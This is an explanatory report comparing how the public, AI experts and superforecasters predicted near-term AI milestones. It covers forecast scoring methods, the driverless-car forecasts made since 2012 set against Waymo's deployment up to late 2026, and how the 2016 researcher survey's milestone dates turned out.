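# Predictions of near-term AI milestones by the public, AI experts and superforecasters, compared with what happened

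## The groups, the kinds of forecast and how forecasts are scored

A near-term AI milestone is an achievement or level of use that artificial intelligence might reach within a few years and that an observer can later check, such as an AI system solving a famous problem in mathematics, or driverless cars providing a tenth of all taxi rides. For about a decade, researchers have asked members of the public, AI specialists and "superforecasters", people who earned the name by their accuracy in earlier forecasting contests, to predict whether AI will reach such milestones by a given date. Many of the dates have now passed, so we can check which group's forecasts were more accurate.

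Governments and companies plan around expert opinion about AI in 2040 or 2050, but nobody can yet check whether that opinion is right. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025. The institute asks the same people about near and distant dates, partly to find out whether those who are more accurate about the near dates tend to hold particular beliefs about the distant ones.

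### Who answers the questions

Surveys of the public mostly recruit participants in one of two ways. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published by Pew Research Center in April 2025, reports an August 2024 survey of 5,410 American adults from a standing panel, which Pew recruits by drawing home addresses at random from across the country. The cheaper method, which LEAP uses, is to take paid volunteers from an online platform and weight their answers. LEAP's organisers began with people who had put a lot of work into the institute's earlier studies, then sought out Republicans over 50 and people with no education beyond high school, because the first round had included few of either. They weighted the roughly 1,400 respondents to match the US population on age, income, education, party and a few other traits. Such weighting can correct a sample's age mix, but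 it can't remove other differences between people who enjoy long forecasting surveys and the rest of the public.

Researchers usually find domain experts through their publications. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) collected about 21,800 names from 2022 papers at five leading AI conferences and in one journal. They found working e-mail addresses for 18,459 of these people and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. LEAP seeks more prominent people and defines expertise more broadly. It looks for highly cited computer scientists and people with top-rated conference papers, but also economists, AI company staff and policy institute researchers. Only 76 of its first 339 experts were computer scientists. An "expert" may therefore be a doctoral student with one accepted paper in one survey and a professor of economics in another. Neither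 group was chosen for skill at prediction, and Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting".

Superforecasters, by contrast, are chosen only for their forecasting record. The name comes from a tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Competing research teams put probabilities on events such as leadership changes in Russia and Zimbabwe, clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea, or movements in the oil price. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) describe in *Forecasting Tournaments* how their team, the Good Judgment Project, won. Its best methods of combining forecasts put the probability on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of all daily forecasts. Each year the project also put the most accurate 2% of its volunteers in elite teams. These forecasters did not drift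 back towards the average, although some of the specialists the project consulted had thought the teams a poor idea because they expected that the winners had mostly been lucky. Most of today's superforecasters come from that top 2%, and the company Good Judgment Inc. has added others who did very well in its open online contest.

This record mostly covers geopolitics over short periods. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the questions generally concerned events more than a month and less than a year ahead, and that the organisers picked them so that a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. Questions about AI often run for several years, and the outcomes that later look most important may be ones that sensible people gave less than a 10% chance. When AI Impacts ranked the factors associated with good forecasting in the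 project, past performance "in the same broad domain" came first, and domain expertise was some way further down. That ranking doesn't clearly favour either group on AI questions, because superforecasters earned their record in another domain and AI researchers lack a comparable record in their own.

There is some evidence that superforecasters' skill carries over to other subjects. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, asked 39 superforecasters and a sample of the public 200 questions on subjects such as inflation, share prices and counts of protests. The best language models of the time did about as well as the public's median answer (half the answers were above it and half below) and significantly worse than the superforecasters' median, so the superforecasters did better than the public on those questions. But most of those subjects have long statistical histories.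 Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, doubt that short-term skill carries over to long-range questions about a technology without precedent. Milestones two or three years out fall somewhere between these two cases, and only the results can show whether the skill carries over to them.

### What counts as a forecast

When people tell a survey whether they think AI will be good for the country, they are expressing an attitude, such as hope or worry, that no later event could prove wrong. "AI will change my life soon" is about the future, but it is a vague expectation because people can disagree indefinitely about what counts as a change and when "soon" has passed. Tetlock and colleagues point out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, depending on context. A forecaster whose prediction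 seems to have failed can also always claim that the event nearly happened or is still coming.

A forecast can be scored only if it has a date and resolution criteria, which are rules set in advance for deciding the outcome. One LEAP question, for instance, is what percentage of US ride-hailing trips in 2027 will be in vehicles that meet Level 4 or above on the standard industry scale of driving automation. Much of the survey literature on AI is less specific. Murphy and colleagues note that Pew asked people for their opinions about AI's impact over the next twenty years without defining measurable outcomes. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge Socially Accepted AI* (2024) reports that experts rated most projections about AI as more likely than the public did, but cautions against reading too much into the absolute ratings because both groups are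 known to forecast badly. Such ratings show how much the two groups differ but not which is more accurate.

Some questions are hard to settle even when they have a date. Grace and colleagues asked when various tasks would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do the task within a year if it chose to. If no laboratory chooses to, outsiders have little evidence of whether one could.

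When a question has strict criteria, a technical detail can decide the answer. One LEAP question is whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 or 2040. These are seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP paper, explains that he looked up the Clay Institute's conditions for recognising a solution. One is that two years must pass after publication, so the answer for 2027 would be "no" even if a correct proof appeared in 2026. Mayland put the chance for 2027 at 2%, and anyone who had read the rule could have given a similar forecast without any view about AI and mathematics.

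### Scoring a probability

For a yes-or-no question the commonest measure is the Brier score. If $f$ is the probability the forecaster gave, and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, then

$$\text{Brier score} = (f - o)^2 .$$

Lower is better. Take an invented case in which someone gives an event a 20% chance and it happens. The score is $(0.2 - 1)^2 = 0.64$. Had the event not happened, it would have been $0.04$. A person who knows nothing and always says 50% scores 0.25 either way, which makes 0.25 a useful mark to remember. (The original version of the score, which the IARPA tournament used, adds up the squared errors for "yes" and "no" separately, and so gives figures twice as large.)

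The logarithmic score looks only at the probability the forecaster gave to what actually occurred:

$$\text{Log score} = \begin{cases} \ln f & \text{if the event happens} \\ \ln (1-f) & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

A higher log score is better, and zero is perfect. The 20% forecast of an event that happens scores $\ln 0.2 \approx -1.61$, against $-0.69$ for a 50% forecast. Brier and log scores treat confident mistakes differently. If an event happens after one person gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are nearly identical, at 0.98 and 0.998, but their log scores are $-4.6$ and $-6.9$. A person who said 0% gets a log score of minus infinity. This difference matters for AI forecasts because an outcome that many people thought nearly impossible can happen within the period the question covers. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, has historically used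 log scores.

Both measures are "proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example of a rule that is not proper, in which the score equals the probability a person assigned to the correct outcome. Someone who believes an event has a 20% chance would expect 0.68 points for saying so and 0.80 for saying 0%, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under the Brier score, the same person would expect a penalty of 0.16 for saying 20% and 0.20 for saying 0%. LEAP awards prizes according to proper scores, while Grace and colleagues paid a flat $50 regardless of the answer.

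### Scoring a quantity

Many AI questions have an amount as the answer, and a single best guess wouldn't show how sure the forecaster is. LEAP therefore asks for quantiles, usually the three values that the forecaster thinks the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. The penalty for each value grows with its distance from the outcome. For the 25% value, the penalty for an overestimate is three times the penalty for an underestimate of the same size. For example, if a forecaster sets that value at 10, the penalty is 3 points when the outcome is 6 and 1 point when it is 14.

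The uneven penalty encourages forecasters to report what they believe. For the 25% value, the score penalizes overshooting at three times the rate of undershooting, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty by giving the number they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below. For the 75% value, it penalizes undershooting at three times the rate of overshooting, and for the median the rates are equal.

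### Why groups do better than their members, and what one result can show

Comparisons between the public, experts and superforecasters nearly always use each group's median, because a combined forecast tends to be more accurate than most of the individual forecasts in it. This finding is known as the "wisdom of crowds". For the median, part of the reason is arithmetic. If the truth is above the median, everyone in the lower half missed by at least as much as the median did, and the reverse holds if the truth is below it. So on any one question the median does at least as well as half the group. The people in that half change somewhat from question to question, and few stay out of it for long.

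Taking the median does not correct a bias that the whole group shares. If AI researchers tend to underrate some line of progress, their median forecast will be off in the same direction, however many of them reply. The Good Judgment Project improved its forecasts considerably with a more complex method, a formula that pushed the group's average further from 50%. But Murphy and colleagues reviewed this literature and found that a simple median performs well across many settings.

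Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. About one in five of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance should occur. One outcome therefore cannot show whether a forecaster is calibrated. The invented 20% forecast above earned a poor Brier score when the event happened, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get that result on about one in five such forecasts. Ten forecasts are still too few to show much, because if ten unrelated events each have a true chance of 20%, there is about an 11% chance that none of them happens and a 12% chance that four or more do.

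AI milestones are also closely related. A year of fast progress tends to resolve many questions to "yes" at once, and fifteen questions about language models may carry little more information than three or four independent ones. The IARPA tournament had hundreds of questions on many different subjects, enough to show that the project's forecasters were hardly overconfident, about the same as weather forecasters. There is no comparable set of questions for AI, and Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

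### Two simple rivals

A good score may just mean that the questions were easy, so researchers usually compare a group's score with that of a method that needs no insight. Two such methods are "no change" and "continue the trend". "No change" predicts that next year's figure will equal this year's or, for a yes-or-no milestone, that it will not happen by the date. "Continue the trend" assumes that growth will continue at its recent rate. These methods are harder to beat than they sound. An earlier study by Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics, and found that they had difficulty outperforming even simple statistical models.

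The ride-hailing question shows how the comparison works. LEAP told its forecasters that driverless vehicles had provided an estimated 0.27% of US trips in the last quarter of 2024. A "no change" forecast for 2027 is therefore also 0.27%. Mayland judged that the share was doubling every year, which would bring it to 2.2% after three years, and he adopted that figure as his own median forecast. The expert median was 7.3%, which would require the share to triple every year. That implies growth would speed up, whereas Mayland thought that regulation and the work of expanding city by city would hold it back.

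The trend is a less neutral baseline than "no change", because someone has to choose which trend to continue. A straight line through the same data would give a much lower figure than repeated doubling. Doubling also cannot continue indefinitely, because it would take the driverless share from 0.27% at the end of 2024 to more than 100% in 2033.

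## Driverless cars: forecasts since 2012 against deployment

Driverless cars have one of the longest records of dated forecasts in AI, and many of the deadlines have passed. Scoring the forecasts takes care because people use the same words for very different achievements. A company can run cars with nobody at the wheel in one suburb many years before such cars become a noticeable part of traffic in any city. A 2015 prediction that Americans would be able to hail a driverless taxi by the end of 2020 came true shortly before the deadline, but only around Phoenix. Most Americans still don't regularly take driverless taxis, so a prediction that they would by then was wrong.

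### What companies, specialists and the public expected

In September 2012, when California's governor signed a law on self-driving cars, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience the technology within five years. Google's project, later renamed Waymo, started carrying members of the public around the suburbs of Phoenix in 2017, with an employee behind the wheel as a safety driver. Waymo opened driverless rides there to the general public in October 2020. Brin's forecast was therefore correct if rides with a safety driver count, and three years too early otherwise.

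Other companies soon promised much more. In August 2016 Ford said it would have large numbers of cars without steering wheels or pedals working in ride-hailing services in 2021. A month later Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer wrote that autonomous cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. General Motors told investors in November 2017 that Cruise, its self-driving subsidiary, would launch robotaxis on a large scale in dense cities in 2019. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Most would be cars that customers already owned, which Tesla would convert with a software update.

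The best-known specialist forecasts from these years come from single organisations or people, so they have no median to compare with a poll's. The engineers' society IEEE forecast in 2012 that driverless cars would make up to 75% of cars on the road by 2040. METRO Magazine's *By 2030, 25% of miles driven in U.S. could be in shared* (2017) covered research suggesting that shared, electric, self-driving cars could account for a quarter of all US miles by 2030. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to direct MIT's AI laboratory, was more sceptical. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, which he has reviewed every New Year since. He thought that driverless taxi services would not reach ten major US cities before 2025, and that no service would take passengers between arbitrary addresses, even within a limited area, before 2032.

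In May 2017, Pew Research Center asked 4,135 American adults when most vehicles on the road would be driverless. About two-thirds expected this within fifty years, but only 9% within ten.

| Forecast | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Industry** | | |
| Google, 2012: ordinary people can experience the technology | 2017 | Met with a safety driver in 2017; without one in 2020, three years late |
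| Ford, 2016: high-volume driverless ride-hailing | 2021 | Never happened; Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| Lyft, 2016: most Lyft rides are autonomous | 2021 | Five years late so far; under 1% of all US ride-hailing trips |
| GM, 2017: large-scale robotaxi service in dense cities | 2019 | A small public service from 2022, three years late; GM later gave up |
| Tesla, 2019: over a million robotaxis | 2020 | More than five years late so far |
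| **Specialists** | | |
| IEEE, 2012: up to 75% of cars | 2040 | Not yet due |
| Research in METRO Magazine, 2017: a quarter of US miles | 2030 | Not yet due; well under 0.01% of miles |
| Brooks, 2018: ten major US cities | Not before 2025 | Right; happened in 2026 |
| Brooks, 2018: arbitrary addresses in a limited area | Not before 2032 | Probably too cautious by several years |
| **Public** | | |
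| Pew, 2017: 9% expect most vehicles to be driverless within ten years | 2027 | Almost certain to be wrong |
| Pew, 2017: about two-thirds expect it within fifty years | 2067 | Not yet due |

The companies' errors were largest where they promised that driverless cars would be common. GM and Google were off by about three years in forecasting a service that the public could use somewhere, but Zimmer's forecast is not close to coming true. LEAP's median expert expects driverless vehicles to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030. If that is right, they will not provide a majority until at least nine years after Zimmer's date.

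Brooks has the best record in the table, but "not before 2025" is easier to get right than "in 2021". It fails only if the event comes early, so it would have been just as correct if driverless taxis had never reached ten cities. His 2032 forecast probably did fail that way, because Waymo's customers in San Francisco can already travel between most addresses in the service area. However, the car may choose a stopping place a short walk away, so the forecast could still be defended on a strict reading of "arbitrary".

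The public was more cautious than the executives. Nine in ten of Pew's respondents did not expect most vehicles to be driverless within a decade. But Pew's question covered all vehicles, which is a much higher bar than one taxi company's rides, and a forecast as wide as "ten to fifty years" is likely to be right.

### Deployment up to late 2026

Two accidents did a lot to slow the industry. In March 2018 an Uber test car with a safety driver struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Uber halted its tests, and in 2020 it sold its self-driving unit. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and then dragged her while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by December 2024, when it stopped funding the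 robotaxi business.

Waymo became the clear leader in the US. It gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). In February 2026 it was giving over 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas. It had reached 14 cities by September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) and 15 by the end of October (Hong, 2026). None of these rides has a safety driver. In early November, Waymo was running about 4,000 vehicles and giving more than 500,000 rides a week, according to the investment research company Sacra.

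The service is "available in 15 cities", but the cars are concentrated in a few of them. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens in Denver or San Antonio. The first three areas have about 70% of the cars. A new city may also start with a waiting list. Compton describes Waymo letting people in gradually in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, where tens of thousands had signed up. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that the service opened to everyone in San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio on October 14.

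Growth has also slowed. The best data come from California, where operators must report their trips to a state regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates from these reports that Waymo gave a record 357,000 or so rides a week there in September 2026. That was 50% more than a year earlier, but only 8% more than the previous peak in April. Rides in the third quarter as a whole were 3% lower than in the second. Hubbard notes that the dip coincided with a pause in Waymo's freeway driving that lasted more than two months and ended in late July.

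According to the same filings, Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter, nearly half of them without a passenger. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year. Even doubling the California rate, a generous allowance for other states, would give Waymo less than one in every ten thousand US miles. For driverless cars to reach the quarter of all miles that METRO Magazine's report envisaged for 2030, their mileage would have to grow more than 2,500-fold in four years.

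Tesla is much further behind its promises. In December 2025, S&P Global Mobility (2025) described a small pilot fleet in Austin that charged for rides but still carried safety monitors. In California, Tesla had no permit to test cars without drivers or to charge for driverless rides, and instead ran a charter service with drivers. The million robotaxis Musk promised would be 250 times Waymo's current fleet.

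Outside the US, the large commercial services are in China. IEA's *Autonomous vehicles* also lists Dubai and Abu Dhabi, while companies in Europe, Japan and Korea are still testing. Most private cars are still far from driving themselves. Goldman Sachs analysts expect only 1–2% of new cars sold worldwide in 2026 to have even Level 3 features, which let the car drive itself in some conditions but require the driver to take over on request.

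### Forecasts for 2027 and 2030

In 2025, the experts, superforecasters and members of the public on LEAP's panel answered the same question about ride-hailing with Level 4 vehicles. These vehicles need no human intervention while the system is driving, but may work only in certain places or conditions. Murphy and colleagues report that the experts' median forecast was highest for both dates, the superforecasters' was lowest, and the public's was in between.

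The growth these forecasts now require depends on the current driverless share of US ride-hailing trips, for which nobody publishes an official figure. LEAP estimated the share at 0.27% for the last quarter of 2024. Waymo was then giving between 150,000 rides a week (its own figure for October 2024) and 200,000 (Sacra's figure for early 2025). It now gives half a million, which is 2.5 to 3.3 times as many. If the total number of US ride-hailing trips has stayed about the same, the driverless share is now between 0.7% and 0.9%. An earlier Goldman Sachs forecast implies a similar share. It equated 35,000 US robotaxis with about 8% of the rideshare market, and at that ratio Waymo's 4,000 cars would have 0.9%.

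Taking 0.8% as the present share, the growth factor a forecast needs in each of the next $n$ years is

$$g = \left(\frac{\text{forecast share}}{0.8\%}\right)^{1/n},$$

where $n$ is about one for late 2027 and four for late 2030.

| Group | Median for 2027 | Growth needed in one year | Median for 2030 | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.3% | 9 times | 20% | 2.2 times |
| Public | 5% | 6 times | 12% | 2.0 times |
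| Superforecasters | 2% | 2.5 times | 8% | 1.8 times |

Over the past two years the share has grown about 1.7-fold a year. At that rate it would reach about 1.4% in late 2027 and 7% in late 2030, a little below the superforecasters' median on both dates. At California's recent rate of 1.5-fold a year, it would reach 1.2% and 4%.

The superforecasters are closest so far, and the share would have to grow exceptionally fast to match the experts' and the public's forecasts for 2027. The median expert gave only a 25% chance that the 2027 share would be below 2.3%, and the median member of the public gave the same chance to a share below 2%. Both trends would put the share below those levels but within the superforecasters' range, which ran from 1% (a 25% chance of a lower share) to 4.2% (a 75% chance of a lower share).

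The experts' median forecast for 2030, 20%, is two and a half times the superforecasters' 8%, but over four years that is the difference between the share growing by a factor of 2.2 a year and by a factor of 1.8. The superforecaster Dan Mayland told the Forecasting Research Institute that he extended his yearly doubling to 2030 and got 17.3%, which is much closer to the experts' median than to the superforecasters'. The experts differed from him mainly in timing. Their medians for 2027 and 2030 imply that the share would triple every year until 2027 and then grow by only about 40% a year, which is odd for a technology that has barely started to spread. New technologies tend to follow an S-shaped curve, and Mayland thought that robotaxis were only at the beginning of the steep part.

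Waymo's plans could still change the trend. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) cites a report by the news site Semafor that the company wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. At the current rate of about 125 rides per car per week, 20,000 cars would give Waymo a share of about 4%. That would be double the superforecasters' median for 2027, but below the public's and well below the experts'. Other operators would have to make up the difference to reach those higher medians, and some of LEAP's more optimistic panelists expected Tesla to contribute a great deal.

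Rides may not keep up with the number of cars. In California, miles with no ride assigned rose by 50% in one quarter. Hubbard suggests several explanations, including that Waymo has been adding cars faster than customers. The expansion is also expensive. Hong reports that the Alphabet division containing Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. Waymo said in February that its new funding would help it enter more than 20 additional cities during 2026, but it had entered about nine by the end of October. It did meet its earlier plan for the fleet, which was to have 3,500 cars in 2026. One LEAP panelist based a forecast on that plan, and Waymo had about 4,000 cars by October.

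Professional analysts disagree about the longer term, partly because some forecast car sales and others forecast robotaxi deployment. In 2023 S&P Global Mobility expected no widespread use of autonomous technology for a decade. In December 2025 it forecast US sales of about 85,000 autonomous cars in 2035, roughly 0.5% of the market. Goldman Sachs' *Robotaxis Are Forecast to Become a $400 Billion Market in 2035* (2026) projects that the world's robotaxi fleet will grow from about 7,000 in 2025 to 6 million in 2035, nearly doubling every year. The World Economic Forum (2025) expects large numbers of robotaxis in 40 to 80 cities worldwide by 2035. Driverless cars could provide a large share of taxi rides in those cities while remaining rare among the cars people buy.

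### Whether to discount other AI forecasts

Some LEAP panelists treat this history as a reason for caution about AI in general. One pointed out that after more than 15 years of research and over $100 billion of investment, companies are still scaling up their robotaxis. Another called autonomous driving "absolutely notorious historically for overpromising". But cars may be a special case, because a company has to build them, get permission to run them and take responsibility when they injure someone, whereas a software company can offer a new language model to millions of people on the day it is released.

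Regulation explains the delays since 2020 better than it explains the earlier ones. Arizona put few legal obstacles in Waymo's way, but the company did not open a service without safety drivers there until October 2020, and it did so in a suburb with wide roads and good weather. Higher levels of automation also arrived more slowly than Goldman Sachs analysts forecast in 2022, which they attributed to technical constraints as well as regulation. The cars weren't good enough for most of the period in which executives were promising them, so the early forecasts were wrong about the technology too.

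But driving requires unusual reliability, because a taxi without a driver has to handle nearly everything it meets, including rare situations. A car that handles only 99 junctions out of 100 is no use. Even now, Waymo's remote staff step in about four times for every 100 rides in California. An AI system working on a mathematical problem, by contrast, can fail 99 times and still succeed on the hundredth attempt if somebody can check the answer. The driverless-car record therefore gives good reason to expect delays where AI must work unsupervised and mistakes can do serious harm, as in surgery or the control of a power grid, and where its use depends on equipment and permits. It gives much less reason to doubt forecasts that AI will reach a benchmark score or prove a theorem.

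The worst misses in the table came from executives with investors to win over. Some of LEAP's experts also work for AI companies, but the panel includes academics, economists and policy specialists too, and Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between these groups' forecasts. The executives' record is therefore weak evidence of how far to trust the panel's median. LEAP's experts may also turn out to have been much too optimistic about robotaxis in 2027. Mayland guesses that this is because they expected driverless cars to spread about as fast as AI in general was improving. He compares the process to a battery that charges quickly, as AI becomes more capable, and discharges slowly, as companies put it to use. If he is right, the experts misjudged how fast society takes up a technology, and their forecasts of what AI systems can do may be no less reliable.

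The superforecasters seem to have drawn a similar distinction. Their median forecast for the driverless share in 2027 was less than a third of the experts', but the two groups nearly matched when LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. The superforecasters' median was 20.5% and the experts' was 20.4%.

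## Early surveys of researchers and the public, 2016 to 2021

In May and June 2016, a group of academics asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do each of a long list of tasks, from folding laundry to proving new theorems. Over the next three years, robotics experts, readers of a news site and a sample of American adults answered some of the same questions in other surveys. Lay respondents gave much earlier dates than specialists did for when machines would match people at nearly all work.

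### When machines would match people

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey sent to all 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, of whom 352 responded. It defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point at which machines, without human help, can do every task better and at lower cost than people can. Each respondent gave either three dates or three probabilities. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061. Individual researchers disagreed widely. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia gave a 50% chance within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America.

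*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) made the first direct comparison between experts and lay people. In January and February 2017, it surveyed 200 authors from AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. All three groups estimated when a computer would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The AI experts' median date for a 50% chance was 2061, and the readers' was 2039. For a 90% chance, the readers' median was 2060, about half a century earlier than either expert group's.

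Walsh's readers were not representative of the public. They had followed a link at the end of an article about a program that had just beaten some of the world's best poker players, and 85% of the site's readers have a degree. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who had both worked on the 2016 survey, surveyed a more representative sample in 2018. The polling company YouGov interviewed 2,387 American adults and matched them down to a sample of 2,000 by age, gender, race and education. GovAI, the research centre that ran the study, reports in *High-level machine intelligence* that the median respondent saw a 54% chance of such machines by 2028 and an 88% chance by 2068. Averaging the respondents' individual probability curves, as Grace and colleagues had done, gave a 50% chance by 2026.

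*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports another survey of researchers, in which 289 authors from the same two conferences answered a question similar to the one the public had been asked. Most responded in autumn 2019. As a group, they gave a 50% chance of reaching the milestone by 2060.

| Group | Asked in | What machines must do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
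| Machine-learning researchers | 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
| AI researchers | 2017 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2061 |
| Robotics experts | 2017 | The same | 2065 |
| Readers of The Conversation | 2017 | The same | 2039 |
| US adults | 2018 | Almost all economically relevant tasks, better than the median human | 2026 |
| Machine-learning researchers | 2019 | The same, but better than the median human paid to do the task | 2060 |

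The gap looks even larger in the probabilities given for similar dates. The researchers surveyed in 2019 gave a 5% chance by 2030, while three-quarters of the public surveyed in 2018 gave at least a 30% chance by 2028.

### Why lay respondents gave earlier dates

One possible reason is that the public had an easier standard in mind. GovAI doubts this, partly because the gap is so big and partly because a 2017 pilot survey, which it describes as using the 2016 researchers' definition, also produced early dates. But the pilot wording it quotes is much looser. It refers to computers that can "operate with the intelligence of an average human being" and doesn't mention every task or lower cost, so the pilot can't rule out this explanation.

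The 2018 wording also has a loophole. It compares machines with "the median human (today) at each task", so on a literal reading, a machine could pass at surgery by being slightly better than someone with no training. The 2019 version fixed this by specifying people paid to do the task.

Walsh's survey is better evidence because everyone in it saw the same wording, and the readers' forecast was still 22 years earlier than the AI experts'. Among researchers, the definition seems to have made little difference. Grace and colleagues used the strictest standard in the table and Walsh arguably the loosest, but the researchers' forecast was 2061 in both surveys. Lay people may have pictured something easier when they read the same sentence, but it would have to be much easier to explain a gap of two decades.

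Another possibility is that many people had never thought about the date. Some survey respondents say "50%" when they have no idea, which looks like a bold forecast if the question is about the next ten years. According to GovAI's *Appendix A*, the team also replaced "don't know" and missing answers with the overall average. For 2028, the average and the median were both 54%, so the middle respondent may well have given no number at all. The gap remains, since the people who did answer averaged 54%, but replacing the missing answers makes the figure look more like a considered opinion than it was.

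A third of researchers in the 2016 survey said they had given the timing of human-level AI little or very little thought. Respondents gave it an even chance of arriving within 45 years, but when Grace and colleagues asked some of them about the automation of all occupations, a logically very similar event, the estimate was 122 years. Three surveys produced dates close to 2060, perhaps partly because of a convention in the field.

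There was probably a real difference in expectations as well. In Walsh's survey, people who gave earlier dates also tended to think that more occupations were at risk within two decades. On average, the readers thought 36.5 of 70 occupations were at risk, compared with 31.1 for the AI experts, which suggests that their dates reflected a general view of how fast AI was advancing. That view was not necessarily optimistic, since more of the American adults expected human-level AI to do harm than expected it to do good.

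Many specialists at the time thought outsiders expected too much of AI too soon. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists what 74 researchers considered the main misunderstandings behind people's worries about AI. Thirteen said people underestimated how far away general AI was at the current rate of progress, and only two said people overestimated it. Walsh concluded that public expectations needed dampening, and named natural language understanding among the fundamental problems still holding AI back.

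By spring 2026 the order had reversed on at least one question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median dates of 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public for when AI will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The reversal may partly reflect the different question as well as changes in opinion, because completing these tasks is a far narrower achievement than doing nearly all human work.

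### Scoring the 2016 milestones

Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 narrower tasks. Each respondent saw only a few, so 24 to 52 people judged each task. For six of these tasks, the table below compares the year the averaged forecast reached a 50% probability with the year AI arguably achieved the task.

| Milestone | Even chance by | Reached | How early it came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019 | 1 year |
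| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2024 | 2021 | 3 years |
| Translate as well as a bilingual person with no training in translation | 2024 | About 2023 | About 1 year |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | 2023 | 3 years |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2027 | 2025, on a lenient reading | 2 years |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2025 | 25 years |

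The poker date is fairly certain. Zhang and colleagues count the milestone as met in July 2019, when researchers at Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University published Pluribus, a program that beat top professionals. For code, the table uses OpenAI's Codex, a 2021 model that could write short programs from a description. The survey described a slightly different task, in which the system was given a specification and several examples of sorted lists, but this difference is unlikely to change the date by more than a year.

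The essay milestone is harder to date. Levermore (2023), a researcher who scored all 32 milestones in February 2023, counted it as unmet, although ChatGPT had been out for three months. In March OpenAI released GPT-4, which got the top grade on an American high-school exam in US history that includes essays. But the essay also had to "pass plagiarism detectors". In 2016 that meant software that looks for copied text, while many schools now use programs that look for AI writing. The forecast is uncertain too, because researchers whom the team asked directly for a year gave a median of seven years, or 2023, which would make the error zero if the milestone was met that year.

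No single test covers translation of "most types of text" between "most popular languages". Microsoft announced in 2018 that its system matched human translators on Chinese news, but other researchers disputed this, so dating this milestone to 2023 is a judgement. The song milestone, "good enough to reach" the Top 40, could mean that the song must actually reach it. In November 2025 an AI-generated song led Billboard's chart of country downloads, but a few thousand sales are enough to top that chart.

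The Putnam forecast is the one large miss, and it was far off however the question is read. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best human had scored 90. The model had far more computing time than a student has in the exam, but the survey question set no time limit. By 2019, researchers already expected the milestone much sooner. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, those asked to name a year gave it an even chance of happening within 12.5 years, by 2032.

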